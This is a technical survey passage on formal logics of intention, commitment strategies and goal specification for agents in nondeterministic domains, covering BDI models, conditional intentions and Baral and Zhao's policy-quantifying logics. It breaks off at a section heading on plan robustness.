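Even if we know an agent's whole strategy, we may not know what the strategy is for. Suppose two people go to the same dentist for a filling, and both expect it to hurt. One wants the filling, while the other is a researcher who wants to experience the pain and finds a filling the easiest way to get it. Müller's istit covers side effects as well as ends, so it does not distinguish between two people who follow the same strategy. But if the dentist unexpectedly offers an anaesthetic, the person who wants the filling will accept it and the researcher will refuse.

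A total strategy could include their answers, but only if the tree contains a moment when the dentist makes the offer. Planners rarely have such a complete tree. An agent that keeps track of what its actions are for can also handle options that nobody put in the tree.

### Commitments that guide further planning

Most philosophers before the 1980s thought intentions could be reduced to beliefs and desires, according to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020). On one such view, intending to go to the dentist on Friday is just a special kind of belief that one will go. Michael Bratman argued against such reductions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treated intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to, and held that they have their own norms.

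Someone who intends to get a filling on Friday has to work out how to get to the dentist, whereas someone who only wishes for a filling does not. The intention also rules out conflicting options. She can rationally want to be at the dentist's and at the cinema at the same time, but she can't rationally intend both while knowing that they conflict. Once she has formed the intention, she doesn't weigh up the visit again every time she thinks of it. This saves effort, since dropping one intention may mean revising a whole plan.

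The pain that the patient expects plays none of these roles. She doesn't look for ways to make sure that it hurts, she can accept an anaesthetic without giving up anything she intended, and if the filling turns out to be painless she has nothing to put right. The opposite is true of the researcher on all three points.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the best-known early formalisation of these ideas in 1990. They defined intention in terms of a persistent goal, which the agent believes is not yet true and keeps until it believes that the goal has come true or never will. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of performing the action while believing that it is about to do so. This belief requirement excludes actions that the agent performs by accident.

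In Cohen and Levesque's models, a possible world is a single course of events, and the worlds that fit the agent's goals are among those it believes possible. Anything true in all the worlds it believes possible is therefore a goal, so if a dental patient believes that her filling will hurt, pain is one of her goals. Cohen and Levesque can deny that she intends the pain if she will at some point stop believing that fillings hurt, because she would then drop the pain as a goal, which means the goal was never persistent. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991; BDI stands for belief, desire and intention) points out that this reply doesn't work for a patient who never stops believing it.

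### A tree for every world the agent thinks possible

Rao and Georgeff model each world as a tree whose branches show what the agent could still do in that world. The agent can be unsure which tree it is in. At every moment it has three sets of trees, for its beliefs, its goals and its intentions. It believes a statement if the statement is true at the present moment in all its belief trees, and the same rule applies to goals and intentions.

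A sub-world of a tree is what remains after cutting off some of its branches and leaving everything else unchanged. Each belief tree must have a sub-world among the goal trees, and each goal tree must have a sub-world among the intention trees.

For example, the patient believes that she can go to the dentist or stay at home. Her goal trees contain only the branches on which she gets a filling, and her intention trees contain only those on which she gets it from the dentist she has chosen. "A F filling" (she eventually gets a filling on every branch) is therefore true in her goal and intention trees. In her belief trees only "E F filling" (she eventually gets one on at least one branch) is true, since she could still stay at home.

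These conditions ensure that agents have only goals they believe to be achievable. They do not require every goal tree to be a pruned belief tree, so an agent can expect a side effect without having it as a goal. Fillings hurt in all the patient's belief trees, and therefore also in the goal tree g1, which is a sub-world of one of them. But she can have a second goal tree, g2, that does not come from any belief tree and in which she gets a filling without pain. Because she gets a filling in both goal trees but feels pain in only one, the filling is her goal and the pain is not. The same goes for her intentions. This works however firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt, and she can still use that belief when she decides to bring a painkiller.

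The tree g2 represents something the patient believes is impossible. We include it in the model of a patient who wants only the filling and leave it out for the researcher who wants the pain. Because we have to know what each of them intends before we build the model, we can use the trees to represent the difference between an end and a side effect, but not to discover it.

The model also cannot separate an end from its logical consequences. If an agent intends φ and intends that φ implies ψ, then it intends ψ. The agent also intends every logical truth, which istit avoids by excluding whatever is settled. Rao and Georgeff mention a weaker semantics that would partly solve the problem, but keep the standard one.

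Rao and Georgeff's model also has difficulty with gambles. In the model, which they compare with a decision tree, each possible outcome of a chance event gets its own world, and the agent's options are branches within a world. An agent in s3 of the five-state domain, where a3 may lead to s4 or to the dead end s5, therefore has two belief trees. In the tree where a3 leads to s5, p is out of reach, so pruning cannot produce a sub-world in which p comes true. The agent therefore cannot have p as a goal, even though an agent that wants p should do a3.

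We can avoid this because the model allows an action to have one branch for success and another for failure, both leaving the same moment. If we count s5 as the result of failing at a3, a single tree contains both outcomes, and the agent's goal tree can leave out the failure. So whether an agent can intend to win a gamble depends on whether the modeller describes losing as a failed action or as a different world.

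### When to drop an intention

Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, which are rules about how long an agent keeps an intention. ("Strategy" here does not mean a function that picks choice cells.) Each rule applies to an agent that intends A F φ, and it covers every way events might go.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ | BEL φ |
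| Single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is achievable | BEL φ or not BEL(E F φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL φ or not GOAL(E F φ) |

Suppose an agent adopts its owner's wishes as its goals and intends p. It reaches s2, where it has the key, but its owner no longer wants the door open. An open-minded agent may stop, but a single-minded one must carry on because it can still achieve p. In s5, both types may give up. The open-minded agent may do so because agents in this model can only have goals that they believe to be achievable. An agent could also be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It would be free to give up p, but as long as it wanted p and the key could still work, it would not think again about kicking the door.

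"Until" is weaker here than in the temporal logics described earlier, since an agent also satisfies the rule by keeping its intention forever. A separate axiom against endless postponement requires agents to drop every intention eventually. A blindly committed agent must therefore eventually believe that it has achieved its end. Rao and Georgeff prove this but concede that the theorem is of limited use, because it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

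An agent that intends p must believe that p is achievable. So in the five-state domain, a blindly committed agent that ends up in s5 must keep believing that it can reach s4 until it comes to believe that it is already there. Both beliefs are false in s5, so a blindly committed agent whose beliefs are always true could not have intended p in s3 if a3 might take it to s5. Blind commitment therefore makes sense only for ends that the agent cannot lose the chance of achieving.

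Rao and Georgeff have a more useful theorem about single-minded agents. Suppose such an agent performs only actions it intends, and still holds its beliefs about what those actions lead to after carrying them out. It will then come to believe that it has achieved its end, and if its beliefs are also true, it will actually achieve that end. Rao and Georgeff describe this as a world free of surprises, which excludes the case where an agent takes a1 expecting s2 and finds itself in s3.

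### Marking the choices an agent is set to make

In Rao and Georgeff's model, an agent can intend any statement to be true. Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* starts instead from intentions to act and adds them to ATL. In each state, it marks the actions that each agent is set to choose. An agent that has not made up its mind can have several marked actions. The unmarked actions stay in the model, so the agent can still change its plan.

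The new formula (str_a σ)φ means "if agent a intended to follow strategy σ, φ would be true". To evaluate it, we erase a's marks, mark the choices that σ prescribes, and check φ. The formula can express Broersen's conditional about the communication channel. We mark agent 1's strategy of keeping the channel open and ask whether agents 2 and 3 have strategies that guarantee an agreement if agent 1 follows its marks. Checking a formula takes time proportional to its length times the number of transitions in the model.

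Jamroga and colleagues illustrate the logic with a rocket that carries cargo between London and Paris. Agent 1 can load, unload or fly, agent 2 can unload or fly, and agent 3 can load or refuel. The rocket and the cargo are in London, and the tank is empty. If agent 3 intends never to do anything, the rocket will stay in London whatever the others do.

Jamroga and colleagues then define goals in terms of marks. A group has the goal φ if φ is inevitable given what the group intends, whatever other agents do, but would not be inevitable if everybody's choices were open. This definition is very close to that of istit and has the same fault. Under it, agent 3 has the goal that the rocket stays in London forever, although the agent may just be lazy. They call the definition preliminary for this sort of reason, and admit that it does not fully deal with unwelcome but inevitable consequences.

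### A database of dated intentions

Following Yoav Shoham, van Zee and colleagues represent an intention as a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent intends to perform action a at time t. A planner stores these pairs in one database and its beliefs in another, and the theory specifies how the two must fit together. Their main example is Bobby, a household robot that can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both.

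The framework separates strong beliefs, which do not depend on what Bobby intends, from weak beliefs, which follow once we assume that Bobby will do what it intends. This distinction avoids a problem that Drew McDermott described in 1982. Dudley believes that a train will crush Nell, so he plans to rescue her. Once he takes the plan into account, he no longer believes that the train will crush her, so the plan seems pointless and he drops it. He then believes again that she is in danger, and the cycle repeats. Dudley avoids this loop if he plans from his strong beliefs alone, because his plan does not affect them.

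Bobby treats the results of an action differently from its preconditions. If it intends to buy food at time 0, it weakly believes that it will have food at time 1, and can plan to cook. It can intend to buy the food without believing that it has the money, as long as it does not believe that it lacks the money. A planner can therefore commit to a trip before working out how to pay for it.

The coherence condition applies this idea to all the intentions together. Suppose Bobby intends a at time 1 and b at time 3. Its intentions cohere with its beliefs if its strong beliefs do not rule out the following:

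◇₀(pre(a, x, b)₁ for some action x).

Here ◇₀ means "on some path from time 0", and pre(a, x, b)₁ is the precondition for performing a, x and b in succession from time 1. The action x fills the gap at time 2, for which Bobby has no intention. In general, there must be some way to fill all the gaps so that Bobby could, as far as it believes, carry out the whole sequence.

An earlier version by Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham required only a path on which the preconditions of all the intended actions hold. *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions* (van Zee, Dastani and colleagues, 2015) showed that this requirement is too weak. In its counterexample, a robot intends to fetch the newspaper, bring it to its owner and make breakfast. The preconditions of all three actions hold on one path, but the robot performs none of them on that path.

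The earlier condition can approve a plan that Bobby can't carry out. If Bobby waits at time 0, it can afford food at time 0 and, having spent nothing, equipment at time 1. The preconditions for both purchases hold on this path, so the condition approves a plan to buy both, even though buying the food would leave Bobby without enough money for the equipment.

van Zee and colleagues first required the agent's beliefs, including those about the results of its intended actions, to be consistent with all the preconditions. This was still too weak, because it did not ensure that the agent could carry out all its intentions on the same path. Their 2020 paper solves the problem by giving whole sequences of actions their own preconditions. It is not enough for Bobby's weak beliefs to be consistent, because the logic allows paths on which an agent performs an action without its precondition. (The example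 in the paper does not show this. Bobby intends to buy both items in a tree that has no path on which it does so, which makes its weak beliefs inconsistent.)

When Bobby learns something or adopts a new intention, it revises its strong beliefs first and ignores its intentions while doing so, to avoid wishful thinking. It then revises its intentions under these requirements:

- The resulting intentions must be coherent with its beliefs.
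- The new intention must be among them if it is coherent by itself, even if all the old ones have to go.
- Bobby may not add any other intentions.
- Bobby may not drop more than it has to, so putting back any of the dropped intentions would destroy coherence.

For example, Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, and then adopts the intention to buy equipment at time 1. It drops the intention to cook because it can do only one thing at a time, and the intention to buy food because it can't pay for both the food and the equipment.

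An agent's final plan can also depend on whether it takes in new information and adopts a new intention together or one after the other. Suppose an agent intends to go to the dentist and then eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it adopts the intention to see a film at the time of the meal. If it makes both changes together, it keeps the dentist appointment and drops the meal. If it deals with the news first, it may drop the appointment to keep the meal, and then drop the meal to see the film.

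Giving priority to every new intention seems to conflict with Bratman's point that intentions resist reconsideration. A robot that accepted every order would keep abandoning its tasks. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the decision to adopt an intention comes before the revision, so any resistance has to come from the planner.

The authors also deliberately leave out what intentions are for, and note that agents can therefore discard intentions but not replace them. This omission can also force an agent to keep a pointless intention. Suppose Bobby intends to fetch a shopping bag at time 0 and buy food at time 1, then learns that the shop will be closed. It drops the purchase. But because it can still fetch the bag, the rule against dropping too much requires it to keep that intention, although the bag is now useless.

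If a plan doesn't record what its actions are for, it can also fail to show that one action is a means to another. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and could afford both only by robbing a bank at time 1. These intentions are coherent, and Bobby may end up with the weak belief that it will rob a bank without intending to. Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will never do so, or removing robbery from its available actions. Either change prevents the robbery, but the first represents a refusal as a belief about what is possible. In Bratman's account, Bobby would have to work out how to get the money, and then either adopt robbery as its means or give up one of the purchases.

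### Leaving if someone arrives

A dated pair cannot represent an intention that depends on how things turn out. Suppose Anna is at a party and says she will leave if Ben arrives. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, distinguishes two things she could mean. She may be predicting that Ben's arrival would make her decide to leave, in which case she has no intention yet. Or she may already intend to leave if Ben arrives.

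Ferrero also separates conditions that enable an action from conditions that restrict it. If Anna says "I'll leave if I can find a taxi", she intends to leave and needs a taxi to do it. Ben's arrival is a restrictive condition, because Anna could leave without it but doesn't intend to. The preconditions in Bobby's database are enabling conditions.

One analysis treats the content of Anna's intention as the material conditional "Ben does not arrive or Anna leaves". She would then carry out her intention if Ben stayed at home, and she could make sure of it by locking him out. Ferrero discusses a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive, and who could satisfy the material conditional by killing him. He does not think this case refutes the analysis, since the nurse's professional duties might explain what is wrong with killing the patient. His main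 argument against the analysis is that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and Anna has not achieved anything if Ben never turns up.

The material conditional is also equivalent to its contrapositive. *Conditional Promises and Conditional Intentions* (Sellars, 2023) responds to an objection by Hector-Neri Castañeda based on this equivalence. If intentions follow the logic of their contents, then intending to visit a friend if one finishes an essay would be the same as intending not to finish the essay if one does not visit the friend. Rao and Georgeff's logic is open to the same objection, because an agent that intends something in their logic also intends everything equivalent to it.

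Another analysis treats a conditional intention as suspended until the condition comes true. Dorothy Edgington proposed this for conditional commands, which in her view command nothing if the condition is false. Ferrero objects that a conditional intention constrains the agent even before the condition comes true. Anna should already keep her coat within reach and avoid promising anyone that she will stay until midnight.

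On this analysis, if Anna intends to leave if Ben arrives, she aims to leave in a situation where he has arrived. If he can no longer come, her intention is moot. She has neither carried it out nor failed, and it no longer guides her. She may even try to keep Ben from arriving. In *Don Giovanni*, Masetto intends to beat the Don if the Don tries to seduce his fiancée, but would much rather that he did not try. If Masetto keeps the Don away, he has succeeded in protecting her, but he has not carried out his plan to beat the Don.

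Anna's intention is conditional. Suppose Clara, by contrast, unconditionally intends to avoid Ben, and has a branching plan to leave if he arrives and stay if he doesn't.

| What happens | Anna, material conditional | Anna, suspended intention | Anna, Ferrero's analysis | Clara, who intends to avoid Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben arrives and she leaves | carried out | carried out | carried out | carried out |
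| Ben arrives and she stays | not carried out | not carried out | not carried out | not carried out |
| Ben never arrives | carried out | no intention | moot | carried out |

If Anna would also stay in Ben's absence, she and Clara have the same strategy. But locking the door would serve Clara's end, while it would only make Anna's intention moot. If somebody blocks the exit after Ben arrives, Clara has a reason to hide in the kitchen. Anna's intention to leave gives her no such reason, because hiding is not a way of leaving. The contingent plan for reaching p in the five-state domain is like Clara's, because the agent acts differently in s2 and s3 but for the same end.

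Anna's intention to leave if Ben arrives admits exactly the histories on which Ben does not arrive or she leaves. A logic that considers only admitted histories, as strategic necessity does, therefore reduces her intention to the material conditional. Representing her plan by the options she permits herself, which also suited plans with gaps, avoids this. She permits every option until Ben arrives, and then only leaving. The marks of Jamroga and colleagues can represent this directly. If Ben never arrives, Anna never reaches a state in which her marks restrict her, which fits Ferrero's view that her intention is then moot.

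Philosophers disagree about what happens to a conditional intention once its condition comes true. In an exchange with Kirk Ludwig, Ferrero argues that Anna's intention stays conditional even after she has seen Ben come in. On Ferrero's reading of Ludwig, she then acquires a separate, unconditional intention to leave. Ludwig replies that we should not read the reasons for an intention into its content. The choice would affect how an agent corrects mistakes. Suppose the man at the door only looks like Ben. If Anna still intends to leave only if Ben arrives, she can put her coat down again without changing her intention, but if she has formed an unconditional intention to leave, she has to revise it.

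A similar dispute concerns intentions that do not sound conditional. Hardly anybody who intends to go to the theatre would go during an earthquake, and Ferrero concludes that nearly all intentions have unstated conditions. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass, 2009) raises the issue for contract law, where some hidden conditions on a promise should count as fraud, although no one who makes a promise intends to keep it whatever happens. *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention* (Gillessen) rejects hidden conditions and argues that even an unconditional intention has only limited implications for what one should then infer.

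Commitment strategies let an agent do without most hidden conditions. A theatregoer can intend to go, without conditions, and be open-minded enough to drop the intention if an earthquake starts. This helps a planner because nobody can list in advance everything that would make an action a bad idea. But Anna's plan has to include conditions such as Ben's arrival, because she has to prepare for them before they come true.

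## Stating goals for an agent whose actions can fail

The owner of a robot usually wants to tell it what to achieve and let it choose its actions. If every action had exactly one result, the owner could demand p. In the five-state domain, no policy guarantees p from s1, so this demand would rule out every policy, including the sensible ones. A more useful order would be "try your best to reach p". Baral and Zhao looked for formulas that express this order and others with a fallback, such as "if you can no longer reach p, go for q".

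A goal of this kind works as a test. Given a domain and a starting state, it accepts some policies and rejects the others.

### Why CTL* is not enough

Neither E F p nor A F p expresses the goal "try your best to reach p", because the quantifiers of CTL* range over all paths the world allows, regardless of the agent's policy.

A longer formula would not help. The next state can be s2, s4 or s5 from s2, and s3, s4 or s5 from s3. The truth of a CTL* formula depends on which steps are possible but not on which actions produce them, so a formula that mentions only p always has the same truth value in s2 as in s3. However, an agent can guarantee p from s2 but not from s3.

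Zhao (2010), in *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, based a proof on the same kind of comparison, using two small domains with the same possible steps. In one, each of two actions leads to a different state, while in the other a single action may lead to either state. No CTL* formula distinguishes the domains, although the agent can choose where it ends up only in the first.

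### The world's paths and the policy's paths

Baral and Zhao's logic, π-CTL*, keeps A and E and adds a second pair of quantifiers, Aπ and Eπ, for the paths that a policy π leaves open. Let Φ(a, s) be the set of states that action a may lead to from state s, and let π(s) be the action that the policy assigns to s. The logic uses two transition relations:

R(s, s′) if and only if s′ ∈ Φ(a, s) for some action a

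Rπ(s, s′) if and only if s′ ∈ Φ(π(s), s)

For a policy that uses the key in s2, R has steps from s2 to s2, s4 and s5, while Rπ has only the step to s4. The truth of a formula at a state s depends on both relations:

- E φ is true if φ is true on some path in R that starts at s.
- A φ is true if φ is true on every path in R that starts at s.
- Eπ φ is true if φ is true on some path in Rπ that starts at s.
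- Aπ φ is true if φ is true on every path in Rπ that starts at s.

The temporal operators X, F, G and U keep their usual meanings. A policy satisfies a goal from s if the goal is true at s with that policy's Rπ. The goal must begin with a quantifier or combine formulas that can be evaluated at a state. "F p" alone is not a valid goal because a policy can lead to several paths, and p may come true on only some of them.

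For strategies without memory, the paths in Rπ correspond to Müller's admitted histories. Aπ therefore corresponds to strategic necessity, and A to settledness.

Pistore and Traverso, in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains*, had already pointed out that a planner can enforce some requirements on all executions of a plan and others only on some. The two quantifiers of CTL* could express this if they ranged over the plan's executions. Baral and Zhao needed both pairs of quantifiers because some goals compare what can happen under the policy with what can happen in the world.

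The pairs can also be nested. The formula A G Eπ F p means that from every state the world allows, the agent could still reach p by following its policy. The policy must therefore also include a way to recover from states that the agent would reach only by departing from it. One of the two apple peelers had such a policy, since she would pick the apple up again after a lapse.

### Seven policies for one door

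Baral and Zhao compare seven policies for an agent that starts in s1. In six of them, the agent takes a1 first. These six differ in what the agent does in s2 (use the key, kick or rattle) and in s3 (take a3, which may lead to p, or a4, which leads to the dead end). Under the remaining policy, π3, the agent takes a6 and then waits.

| Policy | s1 | s2 | s3 | p is possible: Eπ F p | p is guaranteed: Aπ F p | p always stays possible: Aπ G Eπ F p | Wherever p is possible at all, the policy keeps it possible: Aπ G (E F p → Eπ F p) |
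|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | a1 | a2 (key) | a3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| π2 | a1 | a5 (kick) | a3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| π3 | a6 | wait | wait | no | no | no | no |
| π4 | a1 | a2 (key) | a4 | yes | no | no | no |
| π5 | a1 | a5 (kick) | a4 | yes | no | no | no |
| π6 | a1 | a7 (rattle) | a3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| π7 | a1 | a7 (rattle) | a4 | yes | no | no | no |

The first three formulas define what planning researchers call weak, strong and strong cyclic plans. From s1, the first is too lenient, since a policy can satisfy it even if it gives up its chance of reaching p once in s3. The second and third are too strict, because a1 may take the agent to s3, where no policy can both pursue p and rule out s5.

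For an agent that starts in s2, the same three formulas are more informative. Using the key satisfies all of them. Rattling satisfies the first and third but not the second, because the door might stay shut at every attempt. Kicking satisfies only the first. The third formula, "p always stays possible", therefore explains why rattling is better than kicking when there is no key.

The fourth formula is a conditional that has to hold in every state the policy may lead to. In s5, E F p is false, so the conditional is true and the agent is not at fault for being stuck there. In s3, E F p is true because a3 can still lead to p. π1, π2 and π6 prescribe a3 and keep p possible. But π4, π5 and π7 prescribe a4, which makes p impossible when it could still have come true, so they violate the formula. π3 already violates it in s1. If we drop Aπ G and check the conditional only in s1, all six policies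 that begin with a1 satisfy it.

The fourth formula still doesn't rank π1 above π2, although an agent with a key has no good reason to kick the door. It requires only that some path to p remains open, and kicking leaves one open. Adding the corresponding condition for guarantees, Aπ G (A F p → Aπ F p), doesn't help, because all seven policies satisfy it. Its antecedent, A F p, means that every path leads to p, which is true only in s4, where the agent has already achieved p. The antecedent should instead be that some policy would guarantee p.

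In this domain, π-CTL* can single out π1 if we add to the fourth formula the condition Eπ F (not-p and Aπ F p), which means that the policy may lead to a state where p is not yet true but is certain to come true. Only π1 and π4 meet this condition, and the fourth formula rejects π4. However, the combined formula would be a bad instruction for an agent that starts in s3, because the best it can do there is a3, which doesn't meet the added condition. A formula for "try your best" should work in any domain and from any state.

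### Comparing a policy with its alternatives

No formula of π-CTL* can express the goal "guarantee p if you can, and otherwise make sure that p always stays possible". Baral and Zhao (2006) proved this in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies* with two domains that we can picture as two shut doors, where p means that the door is open. The agent can rattle either door, which may or may not open it. For the second door, the agent also has a key that is sure to work. The key adds no new step to R, because rattling could already open the door. If the agent's policy is to rattle, Rπ is also the same for both doors. Every π-CTL* formula is therefore either true of rattling at both doors or false at both, but rattling meets the goal only at the first door, because the key would guarantee p at the second.

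Their extended logic, P-CTL*, adds the quantifiers EP ("there is a policy such that") and AP ("for all policies"). EP φ is true at a state if φ is true there for some policy π′, with any Aπ or Eπ inside φ referring to π′. So EP Aπ F p means the agent has a policy that guarantees p. This formula is true only in s2 and s4.

In *Formulating "Trying Ones Best"*, Baral, Lifschitz and Zhao (2005) give a version of "try your best" that requires three conditions to hold in every state the policy may lead to.

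| Condition | Formula | Policies that meet it from s1 |
|---|---|---|
| If some policy makes p possible, so does this one | Aπ G (EP Eπ F p → Eπ F p) | π1, π2, π6 |
| If some policy keeps p possible throughout, so does this one | Aπ G (EP Aπ G Eπ F p → Aπ G Eπ F p) | π1, π3, π4, π6, π7 |
| If some policy guarantees p, so does this one | Aπ G (EP Aπ F p → Aπ F p) | π1, π3, π4 |

Only π1 meets all three conditions. The first condition accepts the same policies as the fourth formula in the earlier table, because whenever the world contains a path to p, some policy could follow it. π3 meets the last two conditions trivially, because it goes straight to the dead end and never reaches a state where either applies. The second condition is redundant in this domain, but if the agent had no key, it would be the only one that favours rattling over kicking.

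The best an agent can do depends on which policies it can follow. In P-CTL*, a policy assigns one action to each state. Zhao describes a domain where an agent has to reach p and then q. One action from the starting state leads to p, but to reach q the agent has to return to the starting state and take a different action. Only a policy with memory can do this, so Zhao also defines versions of both logics for such policies. If told to achieve p and then q if possible, an agent with memory would have to do so, but an agent without memory would not.

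### When to turn to something else

A fallback goal has to specify when the agent may give up on p and how hard it must then try for q. Baral and Zhao express "pursue p while it is possible, and after that pursue q while that is possible" as

Aπ G ((E F p → Eπ F p) and ((not E F p and E F q) → Eπ F q)).

In a stricter version, the agent must reach q once p has become impossible. The second half then becomes "not E F p → Aπ F q".

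Suppose q means "the owner knows that the robot is stuck", and that in s5 the robot can send a message that may not get through. π1 satisfies the first version if we add the instruction to keep sending the message in s5. No policy from s1 satisfies the stricter version, because the robot may get stuck and no message is certain to arrive. Neither version requires a message if the robot reaches p.

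In both versions the robot may turn to q only when p has become impossible in the world. If the robot can only rattle a jammed door, p remains possible after every failure, so the robot must keep p possible under its policy and may rattle the door forever. Giving up after ten attempts would require a policy with memory. Both versions also let a robot kick the door when it has the key, since the kick might work. A robot that would rather send messages could exploit this, but adding the condition about guarantees from P-CTL* would prevent it.

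A robot may also have to keep a second option available while it pursues the first. Suppose it is travelling to q and must always be able to get to a charger, where p is true. In P-CTL* this is Aπ ((EP Aπ F p) U q), "until the robot reaches q, it has a policy that guarantees p". Its route need not pass a charger. (The formula in the 2006 paper has an additional G after Aπ, which would also oblige the robot to stay at q or keep returning there.)

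### Commands and decision trees

Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso proposed a language for such goals in 2002, before Baral and Zhao. Its basic commands are DoReach, TryReach, DoMaint and TryMaint (the last two for keeping a condition true), and users can combine them with words such as Then, Fail and Repeat. For instance, "DoReach p Fail DoReach q" means that the agent should achieve q if it fails to achieve p. The definitions classify finite executions as successes or failures, and a policy satisfies a goal if none of its executions counts as a failure.

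This language is easier to read than nested quantifiers, but its users have to accept the meanings its designers chose. In Baral and Zhao's translation, DoReach p means Aπ F p, and TryReach p means Aπ G Eπ F p. No policy satisfies TryReach p from s1, so the command is too strict for an agent that has to take a risk. Fail also has one fixed meaning, whereas π-CTL* can express both of the fallback goals above.

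Baral and Zhao also object that DoMaint p and TryMaint p are both expressed as Aπ G p, so that trying to maintain p is no different from maintaining it. They suggest Aπ G Eπ G p for trying, but this is equivalent to Aπ G p. G includes the present, so Eπ G p can be true in a state only if p is true there. If Eπ G p has to be true in every state the policy may lead to, then so does p. A better candidate is Aπ G (E G p → Eπ G p), which follows the pattern of the fourth formula. It requires the agent to leave open the possibility that p stays true forever, wherever that possibility exists, and requires nothing more once p has failed.

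In *Applying the Mu-Calculus in Planning and Reasoning about Action*, Singh attributes the problem with A and E to the structure of plans. A plan is a decision tree, or a decision graph if states recur, in which the agent and the environment take turns. Neither A ("on all paths") nor E ("on some path") captures this alternation.

Singh's remedy is an operator C for a single round of this exchange. C φ is true if there is an action that the agent knows it can perform and knows will make φ true, whatever else happens. The states from which the agent can achieve p then form the smallest set that contains

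- every state where the agent knows that p is true, and
- every state where some action is known to lead into the set.

In the five-state domain, assuming that the agent knows which state it is in, we start with s4. We add s2, because a2 leads only to s4. We can't add s3, because a3 may lead to s5, and we can't add s1, because a1 may lead to s3. The result is s2 and s4, the same states as for EP Aπ F p, and the calculation also gives the action to take in s2. To find where the agent can maintain p, we start with all the states where the agent knows that p is true and repeatedly remove those that have no action sure to keep the agent in the remaining set.

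Because C requires knowledge of one particular action, it also handles the safe with the unknown code. Baral and Zhao's policies assign actions to actual states, so they assume the agent can tell those states apart. Singh's operators describe what an agent could achieve, but "try your best" requires testing a given policy, which they do not do.

Later researchers also built actions into the temporal operators. Pereira introduced α-CTL because CTL's semantics does not distinguish between the actions that produce a step. In α-CTL, the formula for "φ holds next on all paths" is true if the agent has an action whose possible results all satisfy φ. This is much like Singh's C without the knowledge condition.

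dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL*, used this logic for a planner that finds weak, strong and strong cyclic policies. Users can also specify a condition that must hold along the way. In tests on four standard domains, the planner found a strong cyclic policy for every problem. A rival called PR2 also solved every problem and was slightly faster overall, but it cannot handle conditions on the route. When these conditions told the new planner which states to avoid as dead ends, it could skip one of the two phases of its search.

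### Preferences and remaining gaps

The formula for "try your best" in P-CTL* is long, and a reader has to work out from three conditionals that the agent should prefer a guarantee to a lasting chance, and a lasting chance to a gamble. Zhao therefore added a preference operator to π-CTL*. If we write it as ≻, a policy satisfies φ ≻ ψ in any of these cases:

- It satisfies both φ and ψ.
- It satisfies φ, and no policy satisfies both.
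- It satisfies ψ, and no policy satisfies φ.
- No policy satisfies either.

"Try your best to reach p" then becomes

Aπ G ((Aπ F p ≻ Aπ G Eπ F p) ≻ Eπ F p).

Bracketing three goals differently can change which policies satisfy the combined goal. Zhao shows how to translate every formula that contains the operator into P-CTL*, so the operator makes goals easier to write but doesn't extend what P-CTL* can express.

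Using such goals can take a lot of computation. Zhao proves that checking a given policy against a π-CTL* goal is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Deciding whether any suitable policy exists can take exponential time if the domain is given as a compact description of the actions rather than a list of states.

Zhao also mentions orders that these logics cannot express elegantly, such as "never visit the same state twice" or "stay in the first state where you reach p". The formulas describe a state by what is true in it, so they cannot directly express that the agent is in the same state as before.

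All these formulas also give a yes or no, so they cannot rank two policies that both pass. Suppose we add an action to s1 that always leads to s3. A policy that takes this action and then a3 satisfies the "try your best" formula from s1, just as π1 does. The formula sorts policies into only three grades, and these two get the same one in s1, where both make p possible and no policy could guarantee it or keep it possible throughout. But π1 is better, because a1 may lead to s2, where the agent can use the key. An owner who wants the robot to take a1 has to notice this case and write another condition for it.

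## Standards for calling a plan robust

A robust plan achieves its goal, or does as well as possible, across a stated set of futures. Calling a plan robust tells us little until we name the set and the standard. Researchers use several standards, which give different results even for the seven policies for the five-state domain.

### Plans that may, must or can still succeed

The oldest standards are those the policy formulas expressed. A weak plan may reach its goal, a strong cyclic plan always keeps the goal reachable, and a strong plan always reaches it. In s2, kicking the door (a5) is weak, rattling it (a7) is strong cyclic, and using the key (a2) is strong. From s1, no policy is better than weak.

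An agent with a strong cyclic plan can fail forever, for example if the door stays shut at every attempt. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2011) consider such a failure usually acceptable because it happens only on an "unfair" execution. *Beyond strong-cyclic*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, defines fairness exactly. A course of events is state-action fair if, whenever the agent performs an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often. Under this definition, an agent that keeps rattling the door will eventually open it, so rattling succeeds on every fair course of events. Fairness doesn't guarantee that kicking succeeds, because the agent gets only one kick, which leaves it either in s4 or stuck in s5. For the same reason, assuming fairness doesn't make any policy from s1 strong cyclic.

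The usual justification for assuming fairness is probabilistic. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, however small, an agent that never stops trying succeeds with probability 1. The fixed minimum is essential. Suppose rattling wears out the lock, so that the chance of opening the door is 1/3 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/27 on the third, and so on. Every attempt could still succeed, but the probability that the door ever opens is only about 0.44.

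State-action fairness is also too weak for some goals other than reaching a state. Suppose an agent repeatedly picks up a coin and tosses it, and its goal is to get two heads in a row. If heads and tails alternate forever, the sequence is fair because both outcomes occur infinitely often, but the agent never reaches its goal. With a real coin, it would do so with probability 1. Aminof and colleagues therefore prefer to treat the environment as random, with unknown probabilities.

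### The grades in between

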